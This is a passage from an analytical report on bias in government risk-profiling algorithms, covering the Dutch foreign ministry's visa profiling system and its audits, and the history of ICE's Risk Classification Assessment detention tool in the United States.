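A similar loop could keep groups on the fast track. Suppose a group has almost no hits, and officials would refuse 6 per cent of its applications on the regular track but only 4 per cent on the fast track, because they look less closely. Once the group has a favourable profile, its refusal rate stays below 5 per cent and it keeps the profile. This loop may affect more people than the risk loop, because most profiles are favourable.

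### How large is the effect?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many refusals the intensive track causes. Hoekstra told the Tweede Kamer that IOB had no influence on refusal rates, because officials could refuse a visa only on the grounds in the EU's Visa Code. But Terstegge and Hutter expected the lighter checks to lead to fewer refusals for favourable profiles, and the intensive checks to lead to more refusals for risk profiles.

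The ministry points out that extra attention can also help an applicant. An official who would refuse an incomplete application on another track might, on the intensive track, hold an interview, obtain the missing information and grant the visa. If such cases were common enough, the intensive track would reduce refusals, which would tend to remove the risk profiles that sent applicants there. The ministry's *Bias experiment* (2024) found no significant effect from the label alone, but the extra scrutiny could still have one.

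As in Britain, the raw refusal rates don't settle the question. In March 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, officials were refusing 33 per cent of applications on the intensive track and 3.5 per cent on the low-risk one. But the ministry uses past refusals to assign the tracks, so there would probably be a gap anyway.

Bruins Slot also took the fall in refusals on the intensive track, from almost 56 per cent in 2017 to about 33 per cent, as a sign that the algorithm was not producing ever higher refusal rates. This is decent evidence against a runaway spiral, but refusals in the invented example do not spiral either; they settle at 18 per cent. The average for the whole track could fall while some groups near the threshold remained stuck, especially if the mix of applicants was changing.

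### Asylum claims as hits

The other half of the formula is hits, which seem closer to the Visa Code's criteria than refusals do, since they come from other agencies and often concern something a traveller did. The factsheet's examples of agency information include forged documents, refusals of entry at the border and breaches of visa conditions, but also asylum applications.

The ministry exchanges data with the immigration service to find out whether someone claimed asylum after receiving a short-stay visa. Claiming asylum is lawful, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to asylum. But the thresholds use a single hit rate, so a refugee's asylum claim counts towards a risk profile just as a forged passport does.

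The effect is clearest for Yemenis, whose country has been at war for more than a decade. SigmaRed had singled them out as the only nationality with a disproportionate presence in risk profiles, and Bruins Slot explained this to the Tweede Kamer by their hit rate:

| Share of applications with a hit | Yemenis | All other nationalities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asylum claim after a short-stay visa | 2.02% | 0.17% |
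| All hits | 2.46% | 0.63% |
| All hits minus asylum claims | 0.44% | 0.46% |

The last row is a subtraction from her figures, and it assumes that few applications matched more than one list. On that assumption, asylum claims account for the whole difference between Yemenis and everyone else. They also decide which rule applies. At 2.46 per cent, Yemenis as a group are in the band where refusals above 16 per cent create a risk profile, and the minister said that their refusal rate was high. At 0.44 per cent, no refusal rate could create one. (Actual profiles combine several traits, so some groups of Yemenis will have higher or lower rates.)

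There is a case for counting asylum claims, because someone who plans to make one fails the Visa Code's test of intending to leave before the visa expires. The minister said the Yemeni claims came after people's visas had expired, although the ministry elsewhere refers only to claims made after it had issued a visa. But some travellers decide to stay only when the situation at home gets worse, and the Visa Code's other concern is illegal immigration, which poorly describes a lawful asylum claim.

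The ministry seems to have included asylum claims deliberately. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), it listed a rise in asylum applications among the possible consequences of abandoning IOB, alongside illegal residence, exploitation and dangers to public order. So the hit rate probably measures what the ministry wanted to prevent, but it is more doubtful that it measures what the law requires consulates to assess. A dangerous country tends to produce more refugees, and under these rules their claims make it harder for other people from that country to visit.

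### The case for profiles

The ministry mainly argues that officials are biased without profiles too. Terstegge and Hutter accepted this and considered it especially relevant to whether the profiling was necessary. They wrote that officials working in the traditional way might treat applicants differently because of subjective impressions, and that an objective set of rules should prevent this. The ministry also told parliament that IOB makes decisions easier to check.

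There is a serious argument for using profiles rather than relying on officials' own judgement. An official in one consulate may distrust young single men, while a colleague elsewhere distrusts anyone with an irregular income, and neither has to write the suspicion down. A profile applies the same test to everyone who shares its traits, and auditors can examine it. Because a profile must also have a hit rate of at least 1 per cent, officials cannot create one out of prejudice alone.

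The argument is weaker where refusals decide the outcome. Suppose officials have long been too suspicious of a group, and refuse 18 per cent of its applications when a fair assessment would refuse 12. If the group's hit rate is 2 per cent, those extra refusals give it a risk profile. New officials would then receive the earlier bias as a statistic, which they have less reason to question than a colleague's hunch.

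The ministry also tested whether it could leave nationality out. According to Terstegge and Hutter, the results were unsatisfactory because risky applications ended up in favourable profiles and low-risk ones in unfavourable profiles. They give no figures and do not explain how the ministry knew which applications were risky. The test is evidence that nationality carries useful information about risk if the ministry relied on records of overstays and forgeries. If it relied on past refusals, the test may show only that nationality helps to predict officials' past decisions.

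## Four attempts to test the Dutch profiles for bias

The Dutch foreign ministry's data protection officer, an internal official who checks that the ministry obeys privacy law, objected to the visa profiles long before the public knew about them. On 5 March 2021 the ministry adopted an assessment of the privacy risks of its analysis database, the BAO. In a memo a week later, the officer rejected the use of IOB and advised the ministry to stop profiling visa applicants immediately. Press accounts date this advice to 2022, but Terstegge and Hutter, who later reviewed the dispute for the ministry, date the memo to 12 March 2021.

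The officer objected that the ministry had not properly justified its legal basis for profiling. The officer also regarded nationality as sensitive personal data, at least indirectly, according to *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP* (2023), by the government's lawyers, the Landsadvocaat.

The ministry kept profiling, and over the next three years it commissioned a legal opinion and two statistical audits and ran an experiment on its own officials. As far as the published accounts show, none of the four checked whether the profiles picked out people who later broke the visa rules.

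### A legal opinion with a condition attached

The ministry asked Terstegge and Hutter whether it had a legal basis for profiling, whether nationality was sensitive data, and whether the system was lawful as it stood. They studied the law and the ministry's documents but did not analyse any application data. In May 2022 they concluded that the ministry could continue if it told applicants more clearly about the profiling.

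Their approval assumed, without testing, that profiling was a suitable way to assess risk. They left that judgement and the choice of thresholds to the ministry's expertise. They also considered the process fair only if the algorithm was unbiased, which they wrote they could not determine without statistical research.

Part of their reasoning is hard to follow. They argued that a wrongful refusal would be neither a direct nor an indirect result of profiling, because officials test each application against the Visa Code and don't know why a file needs closer examination. But in the same opinion they expected risk profiles to increase refusals by prompting closer examination. If so, those additional refusals, including any wrongful ones, are an indirect result of profiling.

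In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and *NRC* disclosed the system, and the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, summoned the ministry. The government's lawyers had already been advising in March on an inquiry by the regulator. The ministry told parliament it had been advised that the system complied with the law. In October Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the liberal party D66, asked how the ministry could say this if nobody had done the bias test on which the second opinion depended.

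Bruins Slot, by then foreign minister, answered the Tweede Kamer six months later, in April 2024. She didn't mention the regulator. She relied mainly on two studies dated January and February 2024, so the ministry completed both after the question was asked.

### The audit that the ministry rejected

The ministry had first given the statistical work to the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of IT specialists within the Dutch government. The guild analysed 2,459,293 applications from January 2018 to December 2022. Bruins Slot told the Tweede Kamer that the ministry could not accept the guild's final report, and gave several reasons.

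Her first objection was that the guild had answered the wrong question. The ministry wanted to know whether the algorithm was biased, but the guild had examined the relationship between an application's profile and the official's decision. Bruins Slot said that the ministry already monitored this. But the relationship matters because the feedback loop in the profiles exists only if an application's track affects the decision. The ministry seems to have applied this objection selectively, since it accepted a report from the next company it hired, SigmaRed, which investigated the same relationship.

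Bruins Slot also objected that the guild had treated the fast track as a prediction that an applicant was honest and should get a visa, and the intensive track as a prediction of the opposite. She said a track indicates only how much work a file is likely to need. That fairly describes the ministry's instructions to officials, but it is less convincing as a description of the profiles, since the ministry builds them from refusals and from records such as forged documents, and calls one type "risk profiles". An auditor cannot count mistakes without some assumption like the guild's.

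According to the minister, the guild had suggested that officials might suffer from confirmation bias because their decisions did not always match the track. She replied that these departures show officials are not blindly following the advice. Her argument is the better one, because the departures are poor evidence that the track has too much influence, though they don't show that it has none.

Her last objection was to the guild's comparison of the system with Britain's.

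### Can a risk profile be wrong?

The ministry gave SigmaRed a similar dataset, with 2,470,413 applications from January 2019 to January 2024. SigmaRed had to assess the algorithm for bias on protected traits, such as nationality and gender. Its assignment did not cover the officials' own biases or whether the system was legal.

SigmaRed kept only applications that had a profile, which removed nearly the whole regular track. It therefore compared people in risk profiles only with people in favourable ones.

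SigmaRed then ruled out the most common test of such a system, the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags. It argued that this measure did not apply because the algorithm "does not generate predictions" and only sorts applications by fixed criteria. In its view there was "no concept of a wrong grouping". It excluded accuracy and more than a dozen other measures for the same reason.

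Fixed criteria can still produce false positives, just as a smoke alarm that follows a simple rule can go off over burnt toast. Calculating a false positive rate does require a target variable, which TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) defines as the variable that someone tries to predict with an algorithm. SigmaRed considered the official's decision as the target, but reasoned that the system did not predict decisions. It could have used the hits instead.

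Suppose that two nationalities each have 10,000 admitted applicants, of whom 9,900 never produce a hit. If 3,960 of these people from the first nationality and 495 from the second were in risk profiles, the false positive rates would be 40 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Travellers of the first nationality who never produced a hit would therefore be eight times as likely to face extra scrutiny. The comparison would leave out refused applicants, since nobody knows what they would have done, but it would measure something that matters to applicants.

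SigmaRed departed from its own position later in the same audit, when it recommended monitoring the system for "misclassifications". Its example was a nationality whose members suddenly start overstaying because of a crisis at home. Only a small part of the five-year data changes each month, so the group could keep a favourable profile for too long. This is a wrong grouping, which SigmaRed identified by comparing the profile with what travellers did. Similarly, Bruins Slot drew parliament's attention to the claim that no grouping could be wrong, yet promised continuous monitoring to identify potentially wrong classifications.

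### Dividing by the refusals

SigmaRed excluded error rates and instead compared how often different groups ended up in risk profiles. The disparate impact ratio for a nationality is the share of its applications in risk profiles divided by the share for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

For age, gender and marital status, the average ratios were close to 1. For nationality the average was 4.135, with a standard deviation of 7.848, which shows very large differences between nationalities. The average doesn't mean that a typical nationality was four times as likely to be in a risk profile, because a few extreme values can dominate an average of ratios. For example, ratios of 20 and one-twentieth average about 10.

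SigmaRed then divided each ratio by the corresponding ratio of refusal rates. A nationality that officials refused three times as often as everyone else could therefore appear in risk profiles three times as often and still score 1. After this adjustment, which SigmaRed called normalisation, the average for nationality was also close to 1 and the standard deviation fell to 0.064. SigmaRed accepted any score between 0.8 and 1.2, a range it took from Californian guidelines on selecting employees.

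The adjusted ratio can reveal whether the algorithm exaggerates differences in refusals. It can't detect bias that is already in the refusals, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B | A divided by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share that officials should refuse | 8% | 8% | 1 |
| Share that officials do refuse | 24% | 8% | 3 |
| Share in risk profiles | 30% | 10% | 3 |

Officials refuse group A three times as often as they should, and the algorithm reproduces their bias in full. The adjusted ratio is 3 divided by 3, or 1, so the system passes SigmaRed's test. Suppose the ministry then repaired the algorithm so that only 10 per cent of group A were in risk profiles, the same as group B. The adjusted ratio would fall to 0.33, far outside the accepted range, and the test would mark the repaired system as biased.

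The adjustment has another problem if the intensive track itself causes refusals. Some of the refusals that SigmaRed divided by would then be effects of the profiles, so dividing by them would hide part of the harm that an auditor should look for.

SigmaRed also compared 2022 with 2023 and considered the system fair if the relationship between risk profiles and refusals had not changed, so a system that was equally unfair in both years would pass. In its example, 20 per cent of men from Asia are in risk profiles and officials refuse 2 per cent of them. The next year the figures are 22 and 2.2 per cent. SigmaRed considered this fair because the first number is ten times the second in both years. It would have been concerned if the share in risk profiles had risen to 30 per cent instead.

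The audit also mostly tested traits one at a time, with some combinations of nationality and gender, whereas each profile combines at least three traits. The leaked profile of Surinamese men could be badly unfair without changing the average for Surinamese people, or for men, by much.

In its written conclusion, SigmaRed found no disproportionate discrimination by age, marital status or gender "when normalized for historical data". When the minister, Bruins Slot, reported this finding to the Tweede Kamer, she added nationality to the list, with the Yemenis as the only exception, and left out the qualification about historical data. She did acknowledge elsewhere in her answer that past data put some nationalities on the intensive track more often.

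### The Yemeni exception

Yemenis were the only nationality outside SigmaRed's accepted range. They made 0.121 per cent of the applications, or roughly 3,000 in five years if the percentage refers to the whole dataset. Yemeni women fared worse than Yemeni men, with an adjusted ratio of 1.33.

The size of the Yemeni disparity is hard to interpret. In the comparison between groups, the Yemenis' ratio exceeded the upper limit of 1.2 by 14.92 per cent, which implies a ratio of about 1.38. In the comparison between years, their ratio was 0.52, the figure Bruins Slot gave parliament. SigmaRed labelled this second comparison "2023 vs 2022". If it divided the later year by the earlier one, the Yemenis' presence in risk profiles had almost halved relative to their refusals, which would be hard to read as growing bias. If it divided the earlier year by the later one, their relative presence had almost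 doubled.

The minister attributed the result to the Yemenis' high hit rate, which came mostly from asylum claims. This is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in the test. Risk profiles depend on both hits and refusals, but SigmaRed adjusted only for refusals. Any nationality with unusually many hits for its refusal rate would therefore tend to stand out, even if the algorithm followed its rules exactly. The audit's one warning thus concerned hits, which are closer to applicants' behaviour than refusals are. Because the test adjusted for refusals, it could not have detected that officials had refused a nationality too often in the past.

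### An effect of 87 percentage points

SigmaRed also tried to estimate whether profiles changed officials' decisions. It reported that, after adjusting for the seven traits the profiles use, a favourable profile was associated with an increase of 86.8 percentage points in the probability of getting a visa. Taken literally, this would mean the profile almost determines the outcome.

The method, inverse probability weighting, is meant to imitate an experiment using past data. SigmaRed trained a machine-learning model to estimate each application's propensity score, the probability that an application with those traits has a favourable profile. It then gave more weight to applications whose actual profile was unlikely given their traits. For example, an application with an unexpected risk profile suggests what would have happened to similar people with favourable profiles if they had been given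 a risk profile instead.

The method needs enough of these unexpected cases. SigmaRed reported an AUC of 0.98 as a sign that its propensity scores were reliable. AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, and 0.98 means that the model correctly ranks a random pair of applications, one from each group, 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Such a high AUC is a problem for a propensity model because it means that people with favourable profiles and people with risk profiles have almost entirely different traits, which leaves hardly anyone to compare.

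The separation is unsurprising because the ministry assigns profiles using the same seven traits. In any one month, two people who match on all seven should have the same profile. The comparable cases must therefore come mainly from groups whose profile changed during the five years, and those groups' applications may have changed for other reasons at the same time.

The few comparable cases also get very large weights. Suppose 1,000 applicants share the same traits, but 990 have a favourable profile and 10 have a risk profile. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 100, so that together they represent all 1,000. If officials refuse one more of those 10, the estimated refusal rate under a risk profile rises by 10 percentage points.

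(SigmaRed also describes the AUC as a measure of how well the profile separates approved applications from refused ones. On that reading, the number is no evidence that the propensity scores are any good.)

The estimate also looks wrong compared with ordinary refusal rates. An effect of 87 points is possible only if officials would approve at most 13 per cent of applicants under a risk profile. In March 2023 they were approving about 67 per cent of applications on the intensive track. Assignment to that track depends on agency records as well as profiles, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap in refusals between the intensive and low-risk tracks was only about 30 points, and adjusting for differences between applicants should normally shrink it.

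SigmaRed warned that it could not infer causation from its result, because it had no data on factors such as an applicant's funds or ties to home. But elsewhere in the audit it wrote that the algorithm "doesn't play a causal role" in the official's decision, and argued from this that the bias against Yemenis probably meant only that officials spent more time on their files. Its analysis doesn't support either the enormous effect or the absence of one. Bruins Slot didn't mention the 0.868 in her answer.

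A better study of the existing data may have been possible, by comparing two groups with hit rates of 2 per cent, one just below the 16 per cent threshold for refusals and the other just above it. The groups should be nearly alike, except that only the second has a risk profile. If refusals then rose in the second group relative to the first, the profile would be the likely cause. SigmaRed did not try this comparison. It considered a related technique, which needs some outside factor that changes people's profiles without otherwise affecting the decisions about them, and concluded that no such factor existed.

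SigmaRed instead recommended an experiment in which the ministry would put approvable applications into a high-risk profile and see whether officials refused more of them. If the applicants were real, officials could refuse visas to some who deserved them. Moving a random selection of intensive-track files to the regular track would test much the same thing with less risk to the applicants.

### Forty-two officials and six invented applicants

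Bruins Slot told parliament that the ministry had since carried out the recommended research, but the experiment she meant was finished before SigmaRed made its recommendation. The ministry ran it in 2023, after an earlier version in 2019, and dated the report 15 January 2024, about three weeks before SigmaRed's audit. It was also a different kind of experiment from the one SigmaRed recommended, because it used no real applications.

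According to the ministry's *Bias experiment*, 42 visa officials each received six invented applications on paper, which staff had based on real ones. One applicant was a Surinamese mother of two who wanted to visit family in Rotterdam, and another was a Filipino celebrity chef living in Los Angeles. Each application gave about a dozen facts and was labelled fast, regular or intensive. Different officials saw the same application with different labels, and every official had two applications with each label. The officials had to approve or refuse each application and rate how certain they were.

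The ministry left out one of the six applications because every official approved it. Approval rates for the other five ranged from 27 to 90 per cent, which suggests that most were difficult enough for a label to affect the decision.

| Label | Decisions | Approved | Average certainty (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 70 | 60% | 0.71 |
| Regular | 69 | 68% | 0.66 |
| Intensive | 67 | 61% | 0.66 |

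The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.57), and approval was lowest under the fast label, the opposite of what one would expect from biased officials. The ministry concluded that the label did not influence decisions and that the system added no confirmation bias.

The design was good because random variation in the labels avoids the problem that undermined SigmaRed's analysis. But the sample was far too small to support that conclusion. The ministry set the sample size at 42 by assuming an effect size of 0.5, which it described as average. The usual convention for the test it used treats 0.25 as medium and 0.4 as large. An effect of 0.5 would mean, for example, that the intensive label cut approvals by about 50 percentage points compared with both other labels.

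The experiment was somewhat more sensitive than planned because each official made several decisions. With 206 decisions, the ministry had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in approvals of about 22 percentage points. A simple calculation from the results gives a 95 per cent range for the intensive label's effect on approvals, from a 15-point drop to a 17-point rise compared with the fast label, and from a 23-point drop to a 9-point rise compared with the regular label. An analysis that allowed for differences between the five applications might narrow these ranges a little.

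The experiment is therefore decent evidence that officials don't simply obey the label, but it provides almost no evidence about the smaller effects that would keep the feedback loop going. In the invented example of a group that normally has 14 per cent of its applications refused, an increase of just over 2 percentage points was enough to keep a risk profile in place. Reliably detecting even a 4-point effect on applications like those in the experiment would take about 2,300 decisions for each label.

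The setting may also have hidden an effect. The officials must have known that they were in a study and that nobody's visa depended on their answers. They may have been more careful than usual, or have guessed from the prominent label what the ministry wanted to find out. But they were also invited in the instructions to go with their first instinct, which might make someone more likely to rely on a label.

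The experiment could not have measured the effect that Terstegge and Hutter expected from closer examination, even with a larger sample, because all participants saw the same dozen facts and could not investigate.

### Falling refusals on the intensive track

Bruins Slot also relied on the ministry's own monitoring. Each week, staff check a selection of recent decisions and discuss departures from a benchmark with the officials concerned. The ministry also monitors the refusal rate on each track. The rate had stayed fairly stable on the fast track. On the intensive track it had fallen from about 56 to 33 per cent, which she cited as evidence against a runaway feedback loop.

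But a change in which applications are on the intensive track could produce the same fall. Suppose officials refuse 60 per cent of weak applications and 20 per cent of ordinary ones. If 900 of the 1,000 applications on the track are weak, officials refuse 560, or 56 per cent. If later only 325 are weak and 675 are ordinary, they refuse 330, or 33 per cent, even though they treat each kind of application as before.

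In this example, the refusal rate is lower because worse profiling sends many more ordinary applicants to the intensive track. More reassuring explanations are that officials may have become less suspicious, or that the extra scrutiny may have helped more applicants complete their files. The pandemic also changed who was travelling. To tell these explanations apart, the ministry would need to publish refusal rates for the same groups over time, along with the number of people from each group on the track.

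### A motion without a vote

In January 2025 the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, published a stricter standard for risk profiling, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering*. Three MPs, Ceder, Tseggai and Bamenga, wanted the government to test the visa profiles against it. In *Motie van het lid Ceder c.s* (2025), they cited a report in which Amnesty International called the ministry's risk profile discriminatory.

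They proposed the motion on 19 March 2025 in a debate with the interior minister, Judith Uitermark. She called it premature, saying they should have put it to the foreign minister. According to the transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, Ceder asked whether a broader motion would cover the foreign ministry anyway. That motion called on the government to apply the standard in every public body that used risk profiling. Uitermark replied that she had no authority over other ministries, but promised to make the same effort with the foreign minister as with everyone else.

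The votes took place six days later. Ceder had his motion held over, so parliament did not vote on it then, and it seems not to have done so since. Parliament did adopt the broader motion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2025). Uitermark had supported that motion only on the understanding that it required an effort and not a result.

The follow-up was mostly consultation. In April 2025 Uitermark's officials drafted a response to the new standard, and the Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota reactie toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025) describes talks with other ministries about how they would apply it. Later that year the foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, told parliament that his ministry was using one "impactful algorithm". He said its consular and visa department had already published the algorithm and that it met all legal requirements.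 This was almost certainly IOB, the only risk model the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken had found in its own review of processes using data on people's origins.

By 2026 the ministry had apparently neither withdrawn the system nor announced a new test of it, but the government was working on better tests for profiling in general. According to the Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, a Dutch standard for detecting bias in profiling algorithms was due that summer. Another new method links an agency's selections to official statistics on people's migration background, without showing the agency the sensitive data. It would probably help little with visa applicants, because most of them live abroad and don't appear in Dutch population data.

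The interior ministry also agreed with outside researchers that the government needed to learn more about how automated risk selection affects the way officials handle files and make decisions. Two years earlier, the foreign ministry had ruled out such an effect in its own visa system on the basis of its experiment with 42 officials.

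## The US detention score that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants inside the United States, uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to advise its staff on whom to detain. ICE began trials in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using the tool nationwide by the end of January 2013. An officer completes the assessment soon after an arrest, the tool makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. The tool could recommend release until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed that option.

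The Dutch foreign ministry's experiment with 42 officials was too small to show how much a label affects decisions. ICE's change to its detention score's recommendations comes much closer to a proper test because it happened overnight and applied to real cases across the country.

### What the tool was for

The Obama administration commissioned a review of immigration detention after a series of publicised abuses. Its author, Dora Schriro, recommended in 2009 that ICE adopt a risk assessment (Koulish and Evans, 2020, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*). Officials promised that the tool would tie detention to danger and the risk of absconding, and make decisions more consistent across ICE's 24 regional offices.

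This aim matched the law. Evans and Koulish explain in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that the US Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention as a way to prevent danger or flight, but not as a punishment.

ICE had another aim. In 2012 it told staff that the tool "was developed to better support ICE immigration enforcement priorities", meaning the groups the government most wanted to deport. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) quotes a similar goal from ICE's 2015 budget request, to "focus costly detention space on criminal and priority aliens". Priority groups don't necessarily overlap with the people most likely to abscond. For example, a government might prioritize deporting recent arrivals to discourage others from coming, even if most recent arrivals attend their hearings.

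The tool generally recommends detention for migrants whom Congress requires ICE to detain, whatever their risk scores. These migrants include people with certain convictions, many people with a final deportation order, and people caught near the border soon after crossing.

The share of people subject to mandatory detention depends on the place and period. The American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* summarises an argument by Noferi and Koulish that these laws stop the tool from working "in a majority of cases". In New York, Koulish and Evans put the share at 35 per cent between 2013 and 2019. ICE also got the law wrong in at least one respect. It programmed the tool to treat detention as mandatory for people facing deportation for violating a protection order, although Congress had not required detention on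 that ground. Evans and Koulish think this error may have affected thousands of people.

### Points and thresholds

ICE kept the scoring rules secret. Evans, Koulish and three colleagues requested them in autumn 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government first replied that it had no such records. They sued, and signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office. The government then gave them more than 1,700 pages of documents and summary data on 1.4 million assessments. They had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and weights, but received none.

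The assessment begins with a check for special vulnerabilities, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and for mandatory detention. The tool then calculates two scores.

The public safety score comes mostly from criminal records. Under the original rules, the charge that brought someone to ICE's attention added from 2 points for a minor offence to 7 for the most serious. Convictions counted for less as they aged. But a single charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added 7 points, as many as a charge of intentional homicide, even without a conviction.

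The flight score came mostly from an interview. Signs that someone might abscond added points. For example, a final deportation order with no appeal pending added 5, and having no stable address added 2. Family, property and other ties to the community subtracted points.

ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm between 2012 and 2016, which Evans and Koulish group into three periods. The thresholds changed as follows:

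| Risk level | July 2012 to January 2014 | January 2014 to February 2015 | From February 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public safety: low | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Public safety: medium | 5 to 11 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Public safety: high | 12 or more | 9 or more | 9 or more |
| Flight: low | −5 or lower | −2 or lower | 1 or lower |
| Flight: medium | −4 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| Flight: high | 2 or more | 3 or more | 9 or more |

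The tool combined the two levels into one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which made no recommendation. This is how it treated people whom the law did not require ICE to detain and who had no special vulnerability:

| Public safety risk | Flight risk | July 2012 to January 2014 | January 2014 to February 2015 | From February 2015 |
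| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
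| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

Under the original rules, none of the nine combinations led to a recommendation of detention without bond. By 2015, five of them did.

The supervisor sees the two risk levels and the recommendation, and can look up the factors behind them but doesn't have to. A supervisor who departs from a recommendation has to write a justification, but none is needed when the output is "supervisor to determine", because there is no recommendation to override. Neither the migrant nor an immigration judge who later reviews the detention receives the assessment.

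### One record under four sets of rules

Daniel, an invented migrant, crossed the border without permission in 2009. Police stop him for driving without a licence and hand him over to ICE. His only conviction, from three years earlier, is for the same offence. He lives with his wife and their son, who is a US citizen, in a house he owns and has lived in for four years. He has no special vulnerability, and no law requires ICE to detain him.

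Under the original rules, each traffic offence adds 2 points, so Daniel's public safety score is 4, which is low. For flight risk, he gets −1 for living with close family, −1 for his settled address, −2 for his son's citizenship and −1 for the house. His total of −5 is just enough for a low rating, and the tool recommends release.

| Rules in force | Public safety | Flight | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
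| July 2012 to January 2014 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 4 (medium) | −12 (low) | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 to June 2017 | 0 (low) | −4 (low) | Release |
| After 5 June 2017 | Any | Any | Detention or supervisor to determine |

In 2014 Daniel loses his release recommendation because ICE lowered the limit for a low public safety risk from 4 to 3, even though it also gave more weight to his family and house. He regains it in 2015 because ICE stopped counting ordinary traffic offences. From June 2017 he can't get it, however low his scores are.

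Under the 2015 rules, ICE gave 14 points for flight risk to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014. If Daniel had arrived in spring 2014 but had the same house and family, his score would be 10, a high flight risk. Even someone with every tie that still counted could subtract only 6 points and would remain a medium risk.

### How overrides changed the rules

By February 2013, a month after the national launch, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. The tool recommended detention without bond for 47 per cent of migrants, but supervisors imposed it on 76 per cent. Supervisors also released 10 per cent, while the tool recommended release for only 0.8 per cent. For another 20 per cent, the tool left the decision to supervisors.

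Many overrides followed local policy. Some regional offices never offered bond to anyone with a drunk-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE let these differences continue and adjusted the tool instead. In January 2014 it told its offices that new scoring rules would "strengthen alignment both with ICE priorities and with the actual Detain/Release decisions", and that it expected fewer overrides as a result.

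Some of the new rules were more lenient. ICE reduced the points for petty theft and illegal re-entry, and the tool began to recommend release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. But ICE also rated drug possession as more severe and lowered the public safety thresholds. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had checked whether people with low scores had absconded or committed crimes after their release.

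ICE was thus fitting the tool to its supervisors' decisions. According to Koulish and Evans, it judged the tool by how often staff overrode it. Britain's visa department had similarly judged its streaming tool by how many red applications officials granted. A designer can lower the override rate by copying supervisors' mistakes. If supervisors habitually detain harmless people with old drug convictions, a tool that starts recommending their detention will seem to improve.

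Overrides can reveal faults in the tool. The most common reason for an override in early 2013 was that the tool recommended bond for people in fast-track deportation, whom supervisors then detained without bond. Supervisors also know things the scores omit, such as whether someone's home country is likely to take them back. A cluster of overrides is a good reason to investigate a rule, but ICE seems to have treated the disagreement as the problem.

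Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, used 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and all 19 versions of the algorithm to examine how officers adjusted to it and how ICE adjusted it to them. Officers adapted to some extent. Their rate of disagreement with the algorithm fell from 30 per cent to just over 15 per cent in the year after the 2012 election, while the version stayed the same. ICE also edited the rules to bring them closer to officers' decisions, and disagreement fell further. But as the 2016 election approached, disagreement rose from about 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent, again with no change in the rules.

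The disagreement also became more lopsided:

| Public safety rating | Disagreement, version used around the 2012 election | Disagreement, version used before the 2016 election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| High | 17.8% | 1.7% |

Koulish and Calvo define punitive bias as a greater tendency to disagree with low ratings than with high ones, after adjusting for differences between cases. By this measure, it grew from 4.7 to 9.9 percentage points, though they caution that the two estimates are not directly comparable.

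Part of the increase may come from the edits to the rules. Under the early rules, a high public safety rating usually led to a recommendation of bond, so an official who disagreed may well have wanted something harsher. By 2016 the same rating led to detention without bond, so a harsh official had no reason to disagree. The measure may therefore understate how punitive officials were at the start and exaggerate the later increase.

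The study also links disagreement to politics. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump for president. Officers disagreed with 26 per cent of low public safety ratings over the surrounding 44 days, but with 43.5 per cent the next day and 53.1 per cent the day after. The rise is suggestive, but there were only about 115 such cases a day on average, and the estimated effect barely reaches statistical significance once the model allows for trends over time.

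### The end of bond

In November 2014 President Obama announced new enforcement priorities, which included people who had entered illegally since the start of that year. In February 2015 ICE rewrote the flight score to match those priorities and stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone. Supervisors could still set a bond on their own initiative.

In New York, this edit coincided with a much larger fall in releases than the one in 2017. The figures come from Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, an analysis of 20,433 decisions that he prepared for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against ICE. (He had earlier worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union.)

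| Year | Decisions | Detained without bond | Offered bond | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 5,159 | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
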